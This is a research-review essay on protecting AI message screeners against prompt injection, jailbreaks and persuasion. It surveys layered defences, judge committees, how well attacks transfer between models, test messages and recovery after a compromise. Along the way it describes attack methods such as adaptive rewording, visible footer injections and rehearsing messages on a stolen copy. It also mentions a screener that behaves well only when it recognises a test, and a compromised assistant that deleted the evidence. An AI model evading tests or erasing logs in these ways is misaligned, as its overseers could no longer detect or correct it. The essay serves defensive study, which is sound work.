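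Getting past one layer can make it harder to get past the next. The assistant tried to send an email in response to about 19% of the submissions that the defences detected, but only 4% of those they missed. Disguising an order well enough to fool a detector seems to make the assistant less likely to follow it, though part of the difference may come from attempts too weak to trigger either layer. *Confidently Wrong* found no such trade-off. Attacks that two widely used detectors missed succeeded against the models behind them about as often as attacks the detectors caught. The detectors and models failed roughly independently, which is still much better than failing on the same attacks.

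Repeated attempts weaken layered defences too. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) studied jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get an AI to produce something its rules forbid, in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. Their defence marks the user's message as data, reminds the model of its safety rules, and has the same model check the response in a fresh context. It did best in every comparison, although on Llama its lead over the safety reminder alone could have been due to chance. Allowing ten attempts raised attack success by 8 to 40 percentage points across the four set-ups tested, including one with no defence.

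| Model and defence | Fixed attacks succeeded | Attacks with ten attempts succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, undefended | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Hiding the responses from the attacker made little difference on Qwen. In a sample of 100 harmful requests, the attacker beat the layered defence on 48 when it could read the responses and on 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed. The layered defence also refused more harmless requests. On harmless prompts written to look suspicious, the refusal rate rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

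When the message was marked as data, 20.3% of fixed attacks on Qwen succeeded. Adding the safety reminder reduced this only to 18.3%, and then adding the check on the response reduced it to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues say the reminder added less because both input defences depend on the model obeying an added instruction, while the final check does not. They note that 73% of the requests that got past the marking also got past the reminder, but this overlap is less striking given that the attacker got past the reminder on 60% of all requests.

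The same final check would help a screener less. A reader can often recognise a harmful response from the response alone, but Gibney's false summary looked ordinary. To find the wrong invoice amount in it, the second model would have to compare the summary with the email, which would expose the model to the attacker's text.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that such overlap figures can hide whether an attacker got a request past two safeguards with one message or needed a different message for each. In the second case, a stack of both safeguards would stop either message. They tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks on two old models. On the main model, the requests that beat any two safeguards overlapped no more clearly than the requests that succeeded in two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. Some requests were easier to get through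 than others, so the experiment could not show that any pair of safeguards shared a weakness.

It did show that a stack of safeguards can look diverse even though most of them add little protection. One safeguard, a model that classifies messages as harmful or safe, cut attack success from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six made no measurable difference. The classifier let through 19% of attacks of another kind. In one test, the seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless requests, more than the 60% expected from their individual results.

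### Committees of different models

Maloyan's experiments with AI judges are the best evidence for combining different models. An adaptive attack called ASA, which evolves its wording over about a thousand trials, fooled Gemma-3-4B alone 73.8% of the time. It fooled committees of mixed models, which decided by majority vote, 39.4% of the time when they had three members, 26.8% with five and 19.3% with seven.

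Comparing the committees with Gemma-3-4B makes them look more effective, because it was the weakest of the five judges. ASA fooled the best judge, Claude 3 Opus, 42.9% of the time, and a committee of three did hardly better. A committee of seven was fooled less than half as often as Claude 3 Opus, but used seven times as many model calls.

Maloyan acknowledges that the Condorcet theorem can't explain the result, because ASA fooled each of the open models more than half the time. The suggested explanation is that an attack tailored to one model works only partly on the others, so they can outvote the model that was fooled. The figures fit this explanation. A committee of seven whose members made unrelated mistakes at equal rates would be fooled 19.3% of the time if each member fell for about 35% of attacks. ASA's success rate was higher than 35% against every judge it attacked directly, but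 about 35% when Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, transferred attacks from open models to leading commercial ones.

The reported experiments do not include a search tuned to the committee's combined verdict. An attacker with access to the whole committee could run that search and keep the wording that won the most votes. A thousand trials against seven models would take 7,000 model calls, which is affordable when a house is at stake. The 19.3% is therefore good evidence of how the committee performs against an attacker who doesn't know it exists, but probably too optimistic for one who can practise on it.

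In preliminary tests, committees of models from one family gained much less. Maloyan attributes this to correlated errors but leaves measuring the effect to future work.

### When an attack on one screener works on another

Transfer is how often attacks built against one model also work on another. If transfer is low, a second screener can stop a message that fooled the first, even if the attacker could have fooled either one alone.

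Maloyan and Namiot found that 50–63% of attacks transferred between open models, depending on the method. The rates were 22–35% from open models to leading commercial ones and 21–32% between commercial models. Russinovich (2026) calculated in *CounterSteer* that only 14.3% of attacks transferred between the two models in the LLMail-Inject contest.

Part of the gap comes from different definitions of success. In the judge study, an attack succeeded if it moved a score by two points or flipped a verdict, while a contestant's email had to get past the defences and make the assistant send the right words to the right address. The models also differed. Two of the judge study's three open models were versions of Gemma, so some of its transfers were between models of the same family. The contest used Phi-3, an open model, and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to give less authority to text from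 outsiders.

Contestants could also tune their emails to particular defences, which may have made the emails less likely to work elsewhere. Neither 14.3% nor 63% is a reliable general rate. When the organisers replayed contest attacks on undefended models, the attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o and 23% on GPT-5. When Russinovich replayed the contest's fully successful texts on another undefended model, gpt-oss-20b, only 6% of the attempts worked.

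How well an attack transfers from one model to another depends heavily on its form. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested computer-optimised strings, which usually look like gibberish. Strings optimised on a small Qwen model succeeded 25–36% of the time on a larger Qwen model, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks in ordinary language can transfer better. *JailBound* (2026) built jailbreaks on a Qwen model, and they succeeded about 21% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without being adapted to it.

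This is a problem for people screening persuasion, because a persuader's message has to make sense to a human reader. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested injections based on principles of human persuasion. Appeals to what other people do and to consistency with earlier behaviour worked most reliably across models. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) found that AI judges almost universally favoured longer answers and italics. Each judge also had its own preferences, some of which contradicted those of other judges, but an attacker can exploit just the shared ones.

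The same benchmark found that successful attacks on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that had beaten the weaker DeepSeek-R1. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* reported the same pattern in its public competition, where attacks that beat robust models transferred broadly, while those that beat weak models worked mainly on other weak ones. An attacker can therefore develop attacks against the strongest likely member of a committee and expect them to work on many of the others. Maloyan and Namiot's data don't fit this pattern, since attacks transferred to open models less often from commercial models than from other open models.

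Low transfer also protects less against an attacker who can easily write new messages. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an AI to write injections against one model and found that the AI could attack other models without further training. An attacker can use such an AI to write a new message for each target. A stack should therefore show every screener the same message, so that the attacker still has to find one that passes them all.

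### Which differences help

Using a screener from a different model family helps somewhat, mainly against messages tuned closely to one model. But Kohli's nine judges, from seven families, were worth only about two independent votes. Model size is not a reliable guide to which screeners to combine. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) found that four specialised judges differed more than 25-fold in how often the same attacks fooled them. It suggested that training and architecture mattered more than size, although four judges are too few to separate the causes.

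Using screeners trained on different data should help against backdoors, but choosing different brands doesn't guarantee different data. Two products may run on the same backdoored model, and developers who build separate models can still collect the same poisoned web pages. The expected benefit of different data is an inference from how backdoors work, because the studies of shared errors don't isolate the effect of training data.

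For claims about people and organisations, consulting different sources may matter more than using different models, because two screeners that read the same planted story can both be fooled by it. Checking a claim against an official register of charities adds an obstacle for the attacker, even if the same model does the checking. Asking a different question about the same source can also help, since the five verifiers described earlier caught false documents that research agents went on to adopt.

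The strongest case is for combining different types of check. In the jailbreak experiments, adding a check on the response helped more than adding another instruction to the prompt. For the widower, one screener could judge the email's rhetoric, ordinary code could compare its bank details with earlier ones, and another program could look up the charity. A sender who had polished the prose would still have to fake a payment history and an entry in the charity register. But each check must detect something. Most of the seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did little, even though they used different mechanisms.

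Using screeners with different owners helps when the threat is the company operating them, since one company could change all its screeners at once. If the screeners are independently owned, a sponsor who wanted lenient screening would have to corrupt several companies. Separate ownership would not help against a persuasive email that both companies' models misclassify, and two companies may rent the same model from a third.

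If the widower could add only one safeguard, a reliable check against a source the sender doesn't control would probably help him more than a second chatbot reading the same email and web pages.

### The cost of adding components

Each screener that reads the widower's mail is another system that can leak it. Each may also have a memory or an account that an attacker can tamper with. If he sees only the final verdict, he may never learn that one of the screeners has been compromised.

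The component that combines the screeners' verdicts can also fail. Bayoumi and colleagues first used a classifier in their defence to decide which messages needed protection. It judged 116 of 300 harmful requests safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks, so the team removed the classifier. A screener that saved money by sending only suspicious emails for closer inspection would have the same weakness, because the most convincing manipulation wouldn't look suspicious.

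Combining a good detector with others can catch fewer attacks than using the good one alone. *MIPIAD* (Muhtadi and Tazwar, 2026) combined a language-model detector with detectors that look at word patterns, using another program trained to weigh their scores. The language model alone caught 98% of injections, while the combined system caught only 70%. But the combined system raised fewer false alarms; the published scores imply that it flagged about 8% of harmless texts, compared with about 53% for the language model alone. A different alarm threshold might have balanced missed attacks and false alarms better. The test used synthetic attacks and no attacker who adapted to the defence.

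The arrangement is more dangerous if another AI reads the screeners' reports and writes the final advice. If a report quotes the email, an injection in the quotation can reach that AI, and a persuasive passage may sway it even if it didn't convince the screeners. An attacker might then need to fool only the last model. Ordinary code that counts fixed verdicts avoids this problem because it never reads the email.

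The counting rule still determines which attack is easiest. Suppose the woman from the charity wants the daughter's warning blocked, and can make each of seven independent screeners wrongly flag it 10% of the time. If any one screener can block an email, the warning is blocked 52% of the time. If blocking takes four votes, that falls to 0.3%, but she then needs to fool only four screeners, instead of all seven, to get her own emails through.

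## How can a defender limit the damage from a compromised screener?

Some manipulative messages will get past any set of screeners, so a defender also needs to limit the harm a wrong verdict can cause. This requires controlling what reaches the screener and what the screener can do to its user, and having a way to detect its failures.

### Showing the model only what the reader sees

Gibney first recommends giving the model only the text that the email program displays. This would remove most of the injections researchers have found on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports 15,387 confirmed injections in web pages and in the technical data that servers send with them. About 87% were invisible to visitors, only 236 were visible, and nearly all the rest had disappeared before the researchers could check.

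The software has to determine what a person would see. Deleting only the formatting code makes things worse, because it leaves the hidden text in place and removes the signs that someone hid it. When 13 models summarised pages containing injected instructions, they followed 3.9% of those instructions if the formatting code had been deleted, but at most 1.1% if the input kept the page's structure.

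An attacker can respond by making the instructions visible. *IntraGuard* (2026) describes a system that plants instructions in conference papers to interfere with reviewers who hand their work to chatbots. Hidden instructions failed against AI that read the pages as images, but a visible line in the footer worked every time on three Gemini models.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) also found that visible orders were the only ones that got past a set of detectors for CVs. Barach used a simple simulation in place of a real AI screener, so the test is weak evidence of how often such orders work. The same paper cites a study of about 200,000 real CVs, which found that invented qualifications can work more reliably than orders. Showing the model only visible text does not protect against invented qualifications.

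In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) turned untrusted text into a picture before the model read it. Developers train models to follow instructions mostly through text, so a model may be less likely to follow an instruction it reads in a picture. The team pooled attacks from two automated methods and 144 hours of human expert work. With pictures, the share of test cases that at least one attack could break fell from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100% to 97.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

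Using pictures as much as doubled the running cost. It also caused errors where every character mattered, which is a problem for a screener that compares account numbers. The protection may not last. When the researchers trained three models on harmless instructions in pictures, the success rate of attacks in pictures rose by 13 to 19 percentage points.

### Giving the screener less to say

A compromised screener can persuade its user through its own summaries and explanations. A defender can limit this by restricting the screener's output to numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a fixed list. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested this approach with AI agents for shopping, scheduling and fixing software. In the shopping agent, one model read each customer review and scored it from 0 to 10 on how strongly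 it supported the product and how relevant it was. The model that chose what to buy saw only those scores. Prompt injections never succeeded in any of the three agents, because the restricted outputs couldn't carry an attacker's instructions.

But a fake review full of praise still earns a 10, and Jacob and colleagues explicitly left misleading content out of scope. This matters more for an email screener, because the label is what the attacker wants. If the choices were "fraud", "asks for money", "asks for a decision" and "ordinary", the woman from the charity might still get "ordinary", but she couldn't make the screener tell the widower that her charity was excellent or that he had to act this week. The widower would also lose the screener's explanation of its judgment.

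The same paper describes an email summariser as secure if the summary goes straight to the user and no AI with access to tools reads it. The user can still receive a false summary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies a similar limit in agents that commit to a plan before reading untrusted text. An injection can't add a step to the plan, but it can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses.

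Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend giving each document to its own isolated model, so that a malicious document can't affect how the system handles the others. With this design, the charity's email couldn't influence the verdict on the daughter's warning, provided the models shared no memory.

A user who wants summaries can keep each original beside its summary. In Gibney's test, the reader would then have seen two different invoice amounts. But few people would compare every summary with its original. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) includes a setting that makes comparison quicker by limiting the AI's answers to quoted passages with citations. Code could then reject any quotation that doesn't appear in the displayed email. But the AI could still leave out an important sentence, even if every quotation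 is accurate.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes tools that trace any claim to its origin and show how reliable the source has been on that topic. For the Apollo-9 wristband, a trace might have shown that all the glowing articles appeared within a few days. The tools would help less with a new charity, which has no track record whether it is honest or not.

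### Limiting what a pass allows

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues follow the design principle that once an AI has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. A person can adopt a similar rule. The widower could use emails that pass the screener for information, but require another check before he changes a payee, sends more than £200 or signs anything. One wrong verdict would then cost him at most £200. He would also need a monthly limit, because an attacker who has fooled the screener once can do it again.

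A screener could also label claims it has checked "confirmed against an outside record," like the "TRUE" stamps in Pennycook's experiment. This would make it clearer that "nothing suspicious found" isn't approval.

Ordinary code can enforce some of these limits, and a code check was the only defence that worked on its own in the long test of chatbot secrets. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes how one product restricts an AI that handles a user's mailbox. In one setting, the AI can file and draft mail but has no tool for sending it, so an injection can't make it send anything. When the user allows sending, the software still blocks mail to any address that has appeared only in the body of an email or in an attachment. Only the user can make an exception, in a settings file that the AI can't access.

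This would stop an order to forward invoices to an address in the text. Judging by the maker's description, it wouldn't stop an order to send them back to the sender, whose address is in the email's header. The AI is also supposed to show the user each message before sending it, but Considus calls this "a speed bump and not a wall", because a manipulated AI could falsely report that the user had agreed.

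A defender should confirm high-stakes requests through a channel the attacker doesn't control. If a screener misses 20% of fraudulent payment requests and a phone call to a known number catches 90% of those, only 2% succeed. The call will only catch that many if people make it properly, so a rule that requires one call a month will probably work better than one that requires ten a day.

Calling to confirm who sent a request doesn't show whether the request is wise. If the widower rang the charity, it would truthfully confirm that the woman wrote the email. To decide about his house, he needs advice from someone who gains nothing either way, such as a solicitor he has chosen himself.

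### Planted test messages

A defender can check a screener by sending it messages that are known to be manipulative. If it misses 5% of a class of attack, the chance that 60 independent tests reveal at least one miss is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

Rarer failures take many more tests to find.

| Miss rate | Chance that 60 tests reveal a miss | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Almost certain | 14 |
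| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

A jump in the number of misses is better evidence of tampering than a single miss, because every screener misses something. A screener that normally misses 5% of tests will miss seven or more out of 60 only about 3% of the time. If an attack has raised its miss rate to 20%, it will miss that many about 97% of the time, so seven misses would make a good alarm threshold. At one test a day, however, 60 tests take two months, and the widower could have changed his will by then.

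The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Sixty rewordings of six scams may be little more informative than six independent tests, in which a screener that misses 5% of scams would show at least one miss only 26% of the time.

Even a perfect score doesn't measure resistance to attacks unlike those in the test. Zhang and colleagues tried seven fixed injection templates on Claude Haiku 4.5 as it read ordinary text, and the injections succeeded 1.5% of the time. On the banking tasks from the same benchmark, a pool of attacks broke 97.6% of cases. These figures aren't directly comparable, since a case in the second test counted as broken if any attack in the pool worked. But a defender who had run only the first test would have thought the model almost immune. Similarly, testing a screener on 60 fake invoices wouldn't show how it handles a year of friendly letters.

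A screener that recognises tests can also behave well only while someone is testing it. Suppose it recognises nine in ten planted messages and catches all of those, but misses 5% of the attacks it doesn't recognise as tests. Sixty tests would then have only a 26% chance of revealing a miss. If it recognises every test, testing won't reveal any misses. Testers can make recognition harder by using real scams that other people received and sending them from ordinary accounts, but they can't be sure that this has worked.

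### A screener trained to be its user

Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, proposes training a model to emulate one person, rather than using a general chatbot that will work for anyone. The model would train on that person's emails, chats and notes. When its predictions of what they wanted were uncertain, it would send them questions and keep training on the answers. It would screen all their messages and do much of their work. Gwern suggests designing for a cost of more than $1,000 a month, and in summer 2026 was exploring a prototype trained on Gwern's own writing.

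Gwern first argues that the model would be safer because it serves a single known person. A chatbot is vulnerable because almost any request would be legitimate from some user, so it can become a "confused deputy", a program that someone without authority tricks into misusing its own authority. A model that knows it is acting for one widower would have no reason to email his passwords to a stranger. Gwern only speculates that this would make prompt injections much harder, and gives no test results.

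A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Guardian Angels* agreed that today's injections would fail but expected new ones to replace them. For example, an attacker might pose as a new source of information about the user's personality, or teach the model a supposedly better way to reflect on the user's preferences.

Serving only one person also does little to protect a screener from persuasion. If the email about the will would move the widower, it should also move an accurate copy of him. Gwern wants the copy to do what the user would do, but better. Another commenter objected that making a copy wiser without corrupting its values would nearly solve the problem of aligning AI with human wishes. A separate screener could still use an accurate copy by showing it the email and measuring how far its answers shifted. Christiano's scheme needs that kind of prediction.

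Gwern also describes the model as allied with its user "by definition", because it shares the user's values. Commenters pointed out that a person's own values can conflict. Someone addicted to betting may want help both to bet and to stop, and copying that person doesn't settle which wish the model should serve. The model may also apply a copied wish to itself, for example by seeking its own status instead of the user's.

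The remaining argument is that regular upgrades and a general advantage for defenders would let these models keep up with attackers. A phisher can't buy a subscription to a personal model and practise on it, as they could with a popular product. A personal model could also learn from an attack once someone had pointed it out, whereas the same attack can keep working on a model that doesn't learn. But outsiders can also train a model that learns from what it reads. The woman could send friendly emails for a year, and their effect on the model would be much harder to find and delete than an entry in a chatbot's memory.

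Gwern accepts that the model would contain the most sensitive possible data and would need extreme security, such as tamper-proof servers. A thief who copied it would get that data and could also rehearse messages on the copy before sending them to the widower. Suppose the persuasiveness of the thief's drafts follows a bell curve. The best of 1,000 drafts will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the thief picks the draft that moves the copy most, and the copy's reactions have a correlation of only 0.5 with the widower's, that draft will on average still be about 1.6 standard deviations more persuasive to him than the average draft, which puts it in roughly the top 5%.

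*Screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user* suggests evaluating a model of a user by how well it predicts that user's reactions to posts in a browsing session the model wasn't given. A model that scored higher would be more useful both to its owner and to anyone who stole it.

An attacker who corrupted the copy without stealing it could write to the widower's daughter in his style and tell her that he had thought the matter over. One commenter preferred "partials", narrow agents that each hold only the data and powers they need. A screening partial might have access to the widower's contacts and past correspondence but not his diary, and be unable to write to anyone. Partials give up much of what Gwern hopes for, but a screener doesn't need what they give up.

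### Human checks

Proposals for handling very persuasive AI include rules for the staff who first talk to a new model. Staff would work in pairs, with partners from very different backgrounds. One partner would have to approve each of the AI's replies before the other could read it. Sessions would be short, with long breaks, and neither person would have the power to change the company's systems.

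A family could use some of these methods. Gwern's great-aunt worries about phone scams, so her daughter already screens all her calls. The widower might ask a friend to read any appeal for a large gift, and agree to give only if the friend approves. If each of them would fall for 30% of manipulative appeals and their mistakes were unrelated, they would both fall for the same 9%. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, that would rise to 19.5%. Pairing people with different backgrounds helps because they are less likely to find the same argument irresistible.

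The helper may have interests of their own. The widower's daughter might investigate the charity thoroughly, but she stands to inherit the house. The proposals also assume that someone the AI has persuaded can't persuade others in the same way. That may be false between friends, since the widower could win his friend over by repeating the woman's arguments. These measures are hard to test without a very persuasive AI. One suggested substitute is to train a strong model to steer a weaker one, but the strong model might only find quirks in the weaker one that people don't share.

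### Recovering after a compromise

A defender might learn of a compromise from a company's announcement, a strange entry in the assistant's memory, a run of failed tests or a fact that contradicts earlier advice. An attacker could also fake the discovery. Telling the widower that someone had hacked his assistant, and that he should ignore its recent warnings, would be an effective way to discredit a working screener. He should confirm any such notice through a separate channel too.

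To investigate a compromise, a defender would need records of what the screener read and what it told him. Gwern suggests keeping everything in an append-only log, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones, and retraining the model from it when necessary. For a screener, the log should include the original messages, the verdicts and summaries, copies of the pages it consulted, and the versions of its model, instructions and memory. The log has to be stored where the screener can't delete it, since one of Li and colleagues' compromised assistants deleted the evidence. The log would also be a valuable target for thieves, so keeping it forever prolongs the risk of theft.

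With those records, he could run old messages through a clean screener and look for verdicts that change. If the original screener went wrong on everything from a certain day, he could find that day within two years of mail in about ten comparisons, each halving the period left to search. A selective attack is harder to date, because most verdicts would still agree. Two uncompromised screeners also disagree sometimes, and if they differ on 2% of 5,000 messages, 100 verdicts will change without any attack. He could start with the changed verdicts that favour the same sender, because if 15 of them helped one charity, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

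He should also search the quarantine folder early, because the screener may have put warnings there that he never saw. He might learn more from finding his daughter's email about the treasurer than from rereading everything the screener passed. The replacement screener should check the charity against outside records, since the same poisoned pages could mislead it too.

Finding the bad advice doesn't undo the beliefs a defender formed from it. He may remember that a charity is well run long after forgetting that the screener told him so. He could start from his recent decisions, list the facts each one depended on, and ask how he would know each fact without the screener. He can then treat any fact he can't support another way as an open question rather than as false, since the charity may be well run even if someone tampered with his screener.

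The order of the review should depend on what he can still change. A pending payment comes first, because the bank may be able to stop it that day. The will can wait a little longer, since he can change it as long as he is alive and competent. If he has already given the house away, he may need a court to get it back.
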